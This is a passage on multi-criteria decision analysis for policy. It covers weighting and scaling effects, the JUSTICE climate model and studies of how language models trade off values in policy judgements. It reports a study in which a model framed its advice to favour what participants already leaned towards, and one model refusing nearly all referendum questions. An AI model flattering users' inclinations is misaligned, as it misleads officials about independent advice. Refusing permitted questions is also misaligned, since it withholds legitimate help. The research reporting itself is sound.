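Several of the studies on that list conclude that one method is better than another. In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Multi-Dimentional Decision-Making Methods*, Triantaphyllou and Mann (1989) used simulation to look for a way to judge such claims. They filled decision tables with random numbers and ran two tests on four methods: the weighted sum, the weighted product, the analytic hierarchy process and a revised version of that process.

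The first test was whether a method still works when all the criteria share a unit, so adding them is clearly right. Suppose one scheme earns 90 million pounds in the north of the region and 10 million in the south, and another earns 45 million in each. The first earns more in total, 100 million against 90 million. But a weighted product with equal weights ranks the second higher, because 45 × 45 is more than 90 × 10.

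The second test was whether the winner stays the same when a losing option gets worse. A weighted sum can fail this test when each scale runs from the worst option to the best. With the workshop's weights, the road beats the railway by 0.633 to 0.600. If the small road scheme earned nothing instead of 45 million pounds, the railway's income would no longer be the lowest, so its total score would rise to 0.689 and it would beat the road, which would stay at 0.633.

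Choosing the best of four methods using two tests is itself a multi-criteria decision, so it requires a method. Triantaphyllou and Mann found that this is circular, because the method used to make the choice could rank a different method first. They called this a decision-making paradox and didn't claim to resolve it.

The paradox rules out a neutral comparison of methods, but some methods can still be better than others. The tests still expose faults, which analysts can often fix, for example by using fixed scales. Random tables are less useful for estimating how often a ministry would encounter such a fault, because ministries don't choose among random projects.

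### Weights, scales and rules

Two methods can favour different policies because they use different weights, put the results on different scales (normalisation), or combine them by a different rule. Published comparisons often change more than one of these at once. As Wątróbski et al. (2023) point out, methods scale the input data differently, so switching methods can change the scales as well as the rule.

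The region's table shows each effect separately. The starting point is a weighted sum on the fixed 0 to 100 scales, with weights of 38 percent for economy, 29 for environment and 33 for social benefit. Each later row changes one thing from that starting point:

| Change | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| None | Road, 50.3 | Railway, 47.3 |
| Equal weights | Railway, 50.0 | Road, 46.7 |
| Scales from worst option to best | Railway, 0.62 | Road, 0.60 |
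| Weighted geometric mean | Buses, 45.3 | Railway, 40.5 |

Any one of the changes would stop the road from ranking first, but they call for different responses. The change of weights reflects a disagreement about how much a tonne or a household is worth, and the geometric mean reflects a different view of whether a large gain should make up for a very poor result. People can argue about both of these judgements.

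The change of scale raises the implied value of connecting a household from about 8,700 to 20,300 pounds a year, only because the social scores lie close together. The increase doesn't reflect anyone's view of what a connection is worth, so the analysts should correct it.

*Are MCDA methods benchmarkable?* (Sałabun, Wątróbski and Shekhovtsov, 2020) compared TOPSIS, VIKOR, COPRAS and PROMETHEE II, varying weighting and normalisation separately. This is a better design than comparing finished packages, and it showed in detail how each setting influences the rankings. But the weights came from formulas. One of these, based on standard deviations, gives more weight to criteria on which the options differ more. For the region, it would assign about 41 percent each to economy and environment and 18 percent to social benefit, though no official or resident would have said that access to work matters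 less. Such weights are useful for testing software but can't replace a judgement about values.

Closely related methods can rank the same options differently. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, describe nine methods that rank options by comparing them with a reference point, such as an ideal option or the average one. They attribute differences in the rankings to the choice of reference point. An ideal policy for the region would have the best score in every column (90, 80 and 50). With equal weights, the buses are nearest to it, at a straight-line distance of 56.8 points, against 70.0 for the railway and 70.7 for the road. Under TOPSIS, an option also scores higher the farther it is from an imaginary worst policy (20, 10 and 20). The score is the option's distance from the worst policy divided by the sum of its two distances, which gives 0.52 for the railway,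 0.51 for the road and 0.46 for the buses. The buses drop from first to third because they are also the nearest to the worst policy.

### JUSTICE: 22 climate policies instead of one

The choice of method can matter for global climate policy. Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which link a simplified economy to a simplified climate, to search for the best path for cutting emissions. One such model, RICE50+, covers 57 regions and finds one path by maximising a single welfare formula.

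Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a model called JUSTICE that returns a range of policies instead. It uses the economy, climate damages and costs of cutting emissions from RICE50+, but a different climate model, FAIR. The search works like this:

1. Twelve software agents each represent a country or group of countries, such as India, Europe or Africa.
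2. For every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses what share of its emissions to cut and what share of its output to save and invest. Both choices go up in steps of 10 percentage points.
3. All the agents receive the same two rewards. One is world economic output, and the other is 1 divided by the rise in global temperature.
4. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the agents adjust their choices to increase a weighted sum of the two rewards.
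5. The researchers repeat the training with 100 different sets of weights and keep the policies that no other policy dominates.

This left 22 policies. Biswas and colleagues highlighted three of them and compared them with the RICE50+ policy:

| Policy | Economic output | Temperature | Inequality of emissions between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Highest | Highest | Higher than the compromise |
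| Climate | Lowest at first, later similar to RICE50+ | Lowest of the three JUSTICE policies | Higher on average than the others |
| Compromise | Slightly below RICE50+ at first, far above it later | About 3.5°C of warming by 2300 | Lowest on average |
| RICE50+ | Between the extremes | Well below the compromise in the long run | Rises sharply, to about 0.5 by 2100 |

The last column uses the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the climate policy is unequal because developing countries may have to limit their emissions while they still need to grow. Under the economic policy, rich countries with high emissions probably emit even more to raise output.

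Neither reward includes fairness, so the compromise policy's low inequality is a by-product. The index also counts each region once, whatever its population. If Japan and India emitted the same total, the index would show no inequality between them, although India has more than ten times as many people. Biswas and colleagues say that fair policy design needs separate goals for equity and a finer division of the world.

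Choosing the three policies also involves a judgement about values. For the "climate" policy, the researchers chose one with slightly more warming than the lowest-warming policy of the 22 because it allows much more economic output.

#### What the search may miss

JUSTICE builds its frontier from weighted sums, so it would miss any compromise between temperature and output that no set of weights ranks first, just as weighted sums never ranked the bus network first. Negotiators might be most interested in those compromises. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they knew of no other algorithm that suited their set-up.

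Choosing another measure of temperature could also change which policies the search finds. The temperature reward is 1 divided by the temperature rise, so a fall from 2 to 1°C increases it by 0.5, but a fall from 4 to 3°C increases it by only 0.083. This means differences between very hot futures count for little, which is hard to defend if each extra degree does more damage than the last.

The model also assumes that all regions share a goal, whereas real governments pursue their own interests. Its policies start deep emission cuts in 2015, which is no longer possible. Biswas and colleagues offer the policies as material for discussion and don't recommend any of them.

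#### Is it the method or the model?

According to Biswas and colleagues, JUSTICE's compromise policy slightly dominates the RICE50+ policy on average temperature and total output. But the two models differ in their climate models, optimisers and time steps as well as in the number of objectives, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from keeping the objectives apart. In the long run, RICE50+ projects lower temperatures than JUSTICE does for its compromise policy, which the researchers attribute to the older model's simple treatment of the climate.

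An earlier version of JUSTICE showed how much such choices can matter. In 2023, Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues tested the utilitarian and prioritarian principles of justice, and an egalitarian one aimed at equalising burdens, in *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE*.

With the climate model from RICE and a single measure of welfare, the egalitarian principle led to 12°C of warming, the utilitarian one to well below 2.5°C, and the prioritarian one to only 0.5°C. When the researchers switched to FAIR, all three led to 4°C or more, and the utilitarian principle led to the most warming. It also led to the most when they kept the RICE climate model but counted welfare and welfare losses as separate objectives. No egalitarian would knowingly choose 12°C of warming, so that result probably comes more from the formula than from a concern for equality.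 However, the prioritarian principle led to less warming than the utilitarian one in all three set-ups.

*Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation* (Reddel, 2022), a master's thesis from Delft, compared four principles of justice, each with welfare losses either merged into total welfare or listed separately. Separating the losses changed the emission paths more than switching to another principle did. Two teams could therefore agree on a theory of justice and still get very different advice because one of them added up gains and losses too early.

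### How much of the disagreement is about values?

The newest JUSTICE results put a number on the role of values. Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026), in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, produced a separate frontier for each principle of justice. They then measured how much the best level of emission cuts varied with three kinds of uncertainty:

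- *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty or disagreement about what is valuable or fair
- *deep uncertainty* about how economies and societies will develop
- uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions

Normative uncertainty explained more than half of the variance in emission cuts in 2050. Deep uncertainty came second, and the climate's response had the least influence. Deep uncertainty grew more important towards the end of the century, as one might expect, since economic forecasts are much less certain for 2090 than for 2050.

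The prioritarian formula led to deeper cuts than the utilitarian one in every socioeconomic scenario. It also placed more of the cuts in rich regions, while the utilitarian one spread them more evenly. Biswas and colleagues found that the principle of justice determined where the cuts took place, while the choice among frontier policies determined how ambitious they were.

The share of variance a factor explains depends on the range of assumptions that researchers test. In an invented example, suppose one theory of justice implies cutting emissions by 40 percent by 2050 and another implies 80 percent, and economic scenarios raise or lower either figure by 10 points. The variance is 20² = 400 from the theories and 10² = 100 from the scenarios, so values explain 80 percent of the total. If the scenarios moved the figures by 20 points instead, the same two theories would explain only half.

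The normative share also depends on which assumptions count as normative. The 2025 slides for *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel) list aversion to risk, aversion to inequality, the preference for the present and the rate at which extra consumption loses value as normative settings. HM Treasury treats the last of these as something economists can estimate, and counting it as factual could reduce the normative share. The 2026 abstract doesn't list the ranges behind its figure, and the 2025 slides describe the full paper on the model as still in review. The result is good evidence that values matter a great deal in this model, but "more than half" can't be assumed to hold for climate policy in general.

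Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful even without knowing exactly how much each contributes. *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) argues that it helps governments see whether a deadlock calls for more evidence or for a debate about priorities. Economists may be able to help two countries that disagree because they expect different growth rates, but a better growth forecast won't resolve a disagreement about how much rich countries owe to poor ones.

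### How to tell whether the method matters

In some cases, one option is so good that the method hardly matters. If the railway earned 71 million pounds a year instead of 20 million, it would dominate the buses and come first under every method in the opening table except the rule that puts economy above everything else. Analysts can find out whether they have such a case with four checks:

1. *Fix the scales.* This stops a losing option from changing the winner by accident.
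2. *Vary the weights.* If one option wins across the whole range that people find reasonable, they don't need to agree on exact weights.
3. *Change the rule.* Analysts should try at least one method that stops gains from making up for very poor results, such as a floor or a veto.
4. *Vary the estimates.* A winner that depends on one traffic forecast is not secure, even if every method agrees on it.

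The range of value method simplifies the second check because it needs only an order of importance. Suppose the officials agree that 1,000 tonnes matter at least as much as connecting 100 households, which matters at least as much as 1 million pounds a year. The railway then scores at least 50 points under any weights that fit this order, while the road can't score more than 46.7, the buses 45 or the small scheme 35. The railway therefore comes first, and the officials don't need to agree on exact weights.

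The third check can still reveal a disagreement. Equal weights are consistent with the officials' order, and under them the geometric mean ranks the buses first. The remaining question is whether a yearly income of only 20 million pounds is acceptable, which is much narrower than the question of how to weigh all three criteria.

Analysts should choose a few methods with different assumptions before seeing the results, and report every winner along with the assumption behind it. Zlaugotne and Gusca, in *Development in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Research*, count more than 200 methods and combinations, so an analyst who wants a particular option to win has many to try. Counting how many methods favour an option means little if several of them are the same weighted sum under different names.

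If the top-ranked policy changes with the method, analysts can look for options that perform well under several views. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (2022) applies a test called belief dominance to investments in energy research. One portfolio dominates another if it performs better under every plausible model and every plausible set of probabilities. Averaging the experts' opinions would give a complete ranking but hide their disagreement. Officials could apply the same test to views of fairness, much as Sen's test does with sets of weights.

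Biswas and colleagues (2025) tried something similar for sharing out the emissions the world can still release while keeping warming below 2°C. They compared utilitarian and prioritarian ways of dividing the effort needed to stay within that limit, and kept policies with a small maximum regret, meaning that they do not fall far short of the best available policy in any scenario. Changing the socioeconomic scenario hardly affected how either principle divided the effort among regions, so governments that disagree about that division have little reason to wait for better forecasts before they debate it.

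## What trade-offs do language models make when they judge policies?

In a weighted sum, anyone can see which weights produced the winner, but a language model that recommends the rail line (B) doesn't list its weights. If an official asks for them, the model will supply some, but they may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Researchers therefore infer its trade-offs from many judgements, much as an observer can infer a price of carbon from what a government builds.

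### Inferring weights from scores

The main tool is the conjoint experiment, which political scientists use to study what voters and leaders care about. The researcher describes many imaginary policies, varies their predicted effects independently, and asks the respondent to score each policy. A regression then estimates how many points each effect adds to or subtracts from the score.

Using its own units, the region might find that 10 million pounds of extra yearly income raised a model's score by 4 points, and that avoiding 10,000 more tonnes raised it by 2. The model would then be scoring policies as if avoiding a tonne were worth 500 pounds.

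In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tested how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, makes trade-offs when judging policies. In each prompt, Chupilkin cast the model as a finance minister, central bank governor or similar office-holder, gave it staff projections of a policy's effects over the next two years, and asked how strongly it would support the policy, from 0 to 100. The policies covered fiscal stimulus, monetary policy, trade, taxation and regulation. The projections listed seven effects, each either high or low, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations for each of the five policy types. Chupilkin ran each of the 640 prompts 100 times, for 64,000 answers in total.

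Every combination appears equally often, so each estimate is the difference between two averages. For example, policies with low unemployment scored 69 on average, compared with 53 for policies with high unemployment.

| Effect | The two levels | Change in score from low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower or higher | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and local pollution fall or rise | −14.5 |
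| Inequality | Gini index falls or rises by 2 points out of 100 | −14.3 |
| Financial risk | Banks stay stable or stress becomes more likely | −12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60 percent of GDP, or 90 percent | −9.0 |
| Inflation | About 2 percent, or 5 percent | −7.1 |
| Growth | 0.5 or 2 percentage points above the baseline | +2.9 |

On average, the model's answers are close to a weighted sum. Adding up the seven effects predicts a score of 99.6 for the best combination and 23.2 for the worst, and the actual averages were 99.3 and 25.9. The weights varied with the type of policy. High inflation lowered the score by 12.9 points in the monetary policy prompts but by only 5 to 6 in the others, as one might expect given central banks' focus on inflation.

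Chupilkin repeated the fiscal stimulus prompts with four other models. High unemployment cost the most points in all five, but the amount ranged from 12 to 42:

| Model | Unemployment | Environmental harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | −12.1 | −6.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −17.5 | −11.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −22.6 | −15.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | −36.1 | −22.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | −41.7 | −10.4 | 4.0 |

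The ratios are more informative than the points because some models use more of the scale than others. GPT-4o reacted about twice as strongly as GPT-4o-mini to both effects, so the two models made almost the same trade-off. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made a different one. Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models, which is fair for four of the five models on this pair of effects.

#### What the figures can't show

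As with swing weights, each figure depends on the size of the change on offer, so GPT-4o-mini doesn't necessarily treat unemployment as five times as important as growth. Growth differed by only 1.5 percentage points and was above the baseline either way, while inflation differed by about 3 points. Per percentage point, growth moved the score by 2.0 and inflation by 2.4, so most of the difference between them comes from the ranges in the prompts. The environmental figure can't be converted to an effect per unit of emissions, because the prompts don't state how far emissions rise or fall. Chupilkin acknowledges that the two-level design is a simplification and leaves finer changes to later work.

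The title's claim about left-leaning models is also less certain than the reported numbers, because the experiment had no human comparison group. Many conservative finance ministers would also reject a package that raised unemployment and put banks at risk.

### Newer models and real referendums

The models in that experiment are several generations old. Most other research on the politics of language models has used questionnaires, and the answers tend to lean left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), for instance, found that open models favoured more welfare spending and environmental protection and opposed liberal economic policy.

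Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether that lean carries over to concrete proposals. First, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. They agreed most with the parties of the left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, the official texts of 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked for a yes or a no. (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the questions in the main version, which left eight.)

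On the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Five of the eight models now agreed most with Die Mitte, the centre party. Part of the drop comes from replacing a four-point answer scale with yes or no, but that can't explain why the order of the parties changed. Grok and Mistral mostly rejected change of any kind, answering yes to 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals respectively, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A model like that might advise the region against both the road widening (A) and the railway without weighing income against the climate.

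Memorised results could explain the models' move to the centre. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision in 47 of the 48 referendums, and news reports of the results were probably in its training data. If centre parties are usually on the winning side, a model that recalled the results would look centrist. Barmettler rejects this explanation because memorised results don't determine which party a model agrees with, but they could still affect it indirectly. Two models showed no significant drop on referendums held after their release, but each had only eight such referendums.

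A referendum also bundles many effects into one question, so even a clean result wouldn't give an exchange rate between tonnes and pounds. Estimating that rate would require a conjoint experiment that gives current models options with stated quantities.

Consulting several models offers less protection than it seems to. On the questionnaire, agreement among the leading models from 19 families was 92.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent among politicians of the same party.

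### Dividing a national budget

A model that scores or votes on policies can approve all or none of them, but a fixed budget forces a trade-off. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt gave the total, described each country's main problems, and listed 72 budget lines across 12 areas. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in total.

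The researchers compared the results with approximate spending shares from OECD and Eurostat data. The last column below shows what each area would get if someone divided the money equally among the 72 lines:

| Area | Actual share | Average of the models | Equal split by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 6.9% |
| Health | 27.5% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
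| Family | 9% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 2% | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany | 9.7% |

Some of these gaps arise because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which take up little or none of the reference budget. If we count only the five areas in the table, health gets about 31 percent of the models' spending and 32 percent of actual spending, and the gap for family spending nearly disappears. The models still give pensions much less, 26 percent against 49, and give housing and employment much more.

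Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. But the models may partly have been dividing money evenly among the lines on the form. As the last column shows, housing gets roughly what an equal split would give it, and so do pensions in GPT-4o's budgets, at about 8 percent. Researchers could test this explanation by dividing pensions into ten lines instead of five and seeing whether their share rises. If it does, the people who design the form are influencing the budget priorities.

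A model's proposed budget can differ from the actual one without being wrong. The actual budget includes pensions that past governments promised, and a model asked how to spend the money isn't being asked to predict what the law already requires. But a finance ministry can't cut pensions by two-thirds just because the money has a better use, so a proposal that ignores those promises is of little practical help.

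Only Claude clearly adapted its budget to the country. It gave pensions a larger share than health in Spain (25.6 percent against 22.4), where the prompt stressed ageing and underfunded care, but a smaller share in Germany (19.7 against 25.7). GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although DeepSeek's share for health in Spain varied from 7 to 24 percent between runs of the same prompt. A ministry that ran the prompt only once could have taken either figure as the model's typical answer.

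### Weights in a formula

Instead of asking a model for an overall judgement, analysts can let it estimate one effect and combine the effects themselves. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, did this for policies against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Their formula for a package of measures is

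score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support.

A panel from the research team estimated the costs, and members of the public rated how much they wanted each measure. To measure harm reduction, the researchers had a language model rewrite short stories about a future harm as if the package were in force, and OpenAI's o3-mini rated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. They then standardised each quantity by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation across 1,000 random packages. A search algorithm looked for high-scoring packages among up to 2 billion combinations.

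Equal weighting was one of seven settings. These five show how much the weights mattered:

| Weights (harm reduction, cost, support) | Average number of measures | Average fall in severity, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

Equal weights favour doing very little here, because the formula adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public support. Each extra measure raises the cost, but it raises support only if it is more popular than the average of those already in the package. Barnett and colleagues chose the average so that the search wouldn't simply pick every measure. This is a reasonable aim, but a user who sees only "one third each" wouldn't guess that equal weights have this effect.

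Standardising, like other kinds of rescaling, changes the exchange rates. If the region standardised its scores and kept equal weights, connecting a household to work would count for about 22,000 pounds a year instead of 10,000. The railway would still come first, but the bus network (C) would replace the road in second place.

#### Visible weights, hidden inputs

Readers can see the weights in a formula but not the judgements that go into it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for models to vote on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote. As "trustees", they estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, in the short and the long term, and a weighted sum of those estimates decided the vote.

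When the weights favoured the long term, the votes moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. On contested subjects, such as immigration, the votes moved towards the answer each model gave when it wasn't representing anyone. Support for more immigration rose from 59 percent to 92.

Fulay and colleagues point out that the models' default answer already matched the experts on every subject with an expert consensus. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether long-term weights improve the judgement or just move it closer to the models' default. Although the weights on time were visible throughout, the models' values could affect the estimates of who would be better off.

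### Letting a model fill in the table

Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, had GPT-4 score each of 13 local climate policies from 1 to 10 on each of 11 criteria, nine of them about quality of life. They ranked the policies with TOPSIS, weighting every criterion equally, and compared the result with scores from members of their own lab, mostly students.

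The human and GPT-4 rankings had the same top four, led by two programmes for safer and more accessible streets. Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can provide a credible starting point for discussion. On the nine criteria that both sides scored, the rank correlation across the 11 shared policies is 0.63. Among the seven policies below the top four, however, it is −0.46, so policies that one side ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. Food rescue programmes came fifth with the human scores and last with GPT-4's. The lab members weren't experts, so this doesn't show which ranking was better, but it does suggest that a model's scores are safer for spotting a few strong candidates than for deciding which policies to drop.

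Scores from separate prompts may not be on the same scale. GPT-4 gave a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for adapting to climate change and 4 to 5 for reducing emissions, even though it described the ban as mainly a way to reduce emissions. Each score came with a sensible explanation, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to object.

In *AI and the experts*, Alia, Anderson and colleagues (2026) plan to compare agricultural policy recommendations from Google's Gemini Pro with those of experts who use a policy analysis tool, on goals that include farm productivity, nutrition and rural poverty. They also plan to compare both with the policies that governments chose. The abstract reports no results. Even a close match with governments' choices would not show whether those policies were good.

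### Do the trade-offs survive rewording?

Inferred weights are useful only if they stay much the same when the question is asked differently. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) reports an experiment in which open-weight models received profiles of real adults in Chile, France and Brazil and chose between pairs of policy proposals on their behalf. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 percent of the choices. In a further test on one model, labelling the ends of a left-right scale changed 20 to 28 percent of the choices.

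Models differ a great deal in how consistently they answer the same question across languages. In the referendums Barmettler used, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 percent of the votes, while Mistral did so on only 50 percent.

A more basic test is whether improving an option makes a model choose it more often. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a test if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the tests without step-by-step reasoning and 59 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing 54 and 74 percent respectively.

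Scoring with any fixed set of positive weights would pass the test every time, just as the improved road always outscores the original. The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the statements also weren't about public policy. Still, the results suggest treating figures like Chupilkin's as averages over many answers, and these averages may predict a single recommendation badly.

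The weights a model seems to give to different values, when inferred from one kind of task, may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured how models traded their own payoff against other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Standard survey-style tasks didn't consistently predict what the models did in games about shared resources, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another. A ministry that wants to know how an AI agent would manage a budget should therefore test it on that task.

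The context that officials add to a prompt can also affect a model's judgement. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports small-scale tests for the research group AlgorithmWatch in which naming a different audience could reverse a chatbot's assessment of the evidence, even when the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. Some government guidance recommends adding this kind of detail, such as which minister a briefing is for.

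### Do officials follow the advice?

Officials use these systems. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27 percent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure ideas. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. This evidence does not show how often an AI recommendation changes a decision.

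Experiments on the general public have had mixed results on whether talking to an AI system changes people's choices. In a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues, cited by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved towards the model's bias, even when it went against their own politics. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But they made much the same donations whether they had talked to an AI system, a person or nobody, so trust in an adviser is a poor guide to its influence.

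The advice may also reflect the person asking. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including support for public policies, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that the model framed its advice to favour what the participant was already inclined to do. An official who leans towards the road could receive arguments for it and mistake them for an independent opinion.

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, officials have colleagues who check their work and ministers who have to defend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Researchers could test officials directly by giving them all the same performance table, attaching a recommendation for the road or the railway at random, and counting how many choose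 the policy the system recommended.

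## Can an AI system tell that a choice has no single best answer?

An AI system may recommend the rail line (B) because it is better than the road widening (A), or only because the system had to return something. An official reading the recommendation can't tell which. Wang argues that current AI agents can't tell either, because designers build them as optimisers, which return whichever option does best by some objective.

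### Why an optimiser never meets a hard choice

There are two usual ways to build an optimiser with several objectives, and Wang finds the same gap in both.

The system can combine the objectives into one number, but that number can't represent a hard choice. As with QALY totals, either one option scores higher or the two tie. Suppose the region weighted economy at about 35.7 percent, environment at 31.0 percent and social benefit at 33.3 percent, so that the road and the railway tied at 48.6 points each. If the road then earned an extra 2 million pounds a year, it would lead by 0.7 points and the system would recommend it, but officials who found the choice hard would still be undecided.

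The system can also keep the objectives separate and return the Pareto frontier. But two options on the frontier may present a hard choice, an easy choice or a tie. The road and the imaginary policy that scores 91, 0 and 0 are both on the frontier, although the choice between them is easy. Two railways could also both be on it if one earned a million pounds more and the other avoided 1,000 more tonnes, but they would be tied if everyone agreed that a tonne was worth exactly 1,000 pounds.

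Engineers can measure how undecided a system is by calculating its policy entropy, which is high when the system spreads its probability evenly over the possible actions. This doesn't help because it doesn't show why the system is undecided. An even split could mean that the options are equal, that the system lacks information, or that the choice is hard.

The argument succeeds against a system that has a single scoring formula or only a frontier. It leaves open whether another kind of program could flag hard choices, and Wang goes on to propose one that might.

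### Can one reward number express every goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have long argued about the same assumption. Their systems learn from a reward, a number received after each action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of such a number.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals this covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function can represent those preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

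- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

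The value of a history is then

value = reward for the first step + γ × value of the rest.

Hard choices violate completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish hard choices from indifference. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana has a preference relation between the two, but someone who can't compare justice with mercy may have none. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability.

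A floor can violate independence. Suppose the region wants the highest expected income, as long as the expected environmental score is at least 15. It prefers the bus network (C) to the road, because the road scores only 10. Now suppose it must choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the railway or the road, with an expected income of 55 million pounds and an expected environmental score of 45. The second gives an even chance of the railway or the buses, with an expected income of 35 million pounds and an expected score of 60. Both gambles meet the floor, so the region prefers the one with the road, which reverses its original preference.

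Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. Someone who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality can accept it and conclude that the region hasn't yet settled on a goal, but anyone who thinks the region may reasonably leave the road and the railway unranked has to reject it.

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective. They argue that weighted sums miss some compromises and that separate rewards help an agent adapt when priorities change. If a new council cares more about emissions, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once, while one that has seen only totals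 has little basis for doing so. Separate rewards also let overseers see which trade-off the agent made and correct it.

These are good reasons to keep rewards separate, but separate rewards alone don't let an agent recognise a hard choice. In Vamplew and colleagues' scheme, the agent works out policies for many possible priorities and a utility function then selects one, so the agent again has a complete ranking when it acts. They come closer to Wang's concern when they suggest that an agent should hand a decision back to people, or shut down safely, if it is too uncertain about which trade-off they would want. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The factory's managers might also find that choice hard.

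### What goes wrong when a system misses a hard choice?

Wang describes three harms and calls them the blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability problems.

Blockage affects attempts to give a system the right values. A panel of ethics experts might agree, with complete certainty, that several sets of weights are acceptable and that none is the only correct one. A system that runs on one set can't reproduce their judgement that some choices are hard, whichever set its designers pick. The problem therefore doesn't depend on doubt or disagreement. Wang exempts pure utilitarians and people who rank principles in a strict order, because their theories supposedly never produce hard choices.

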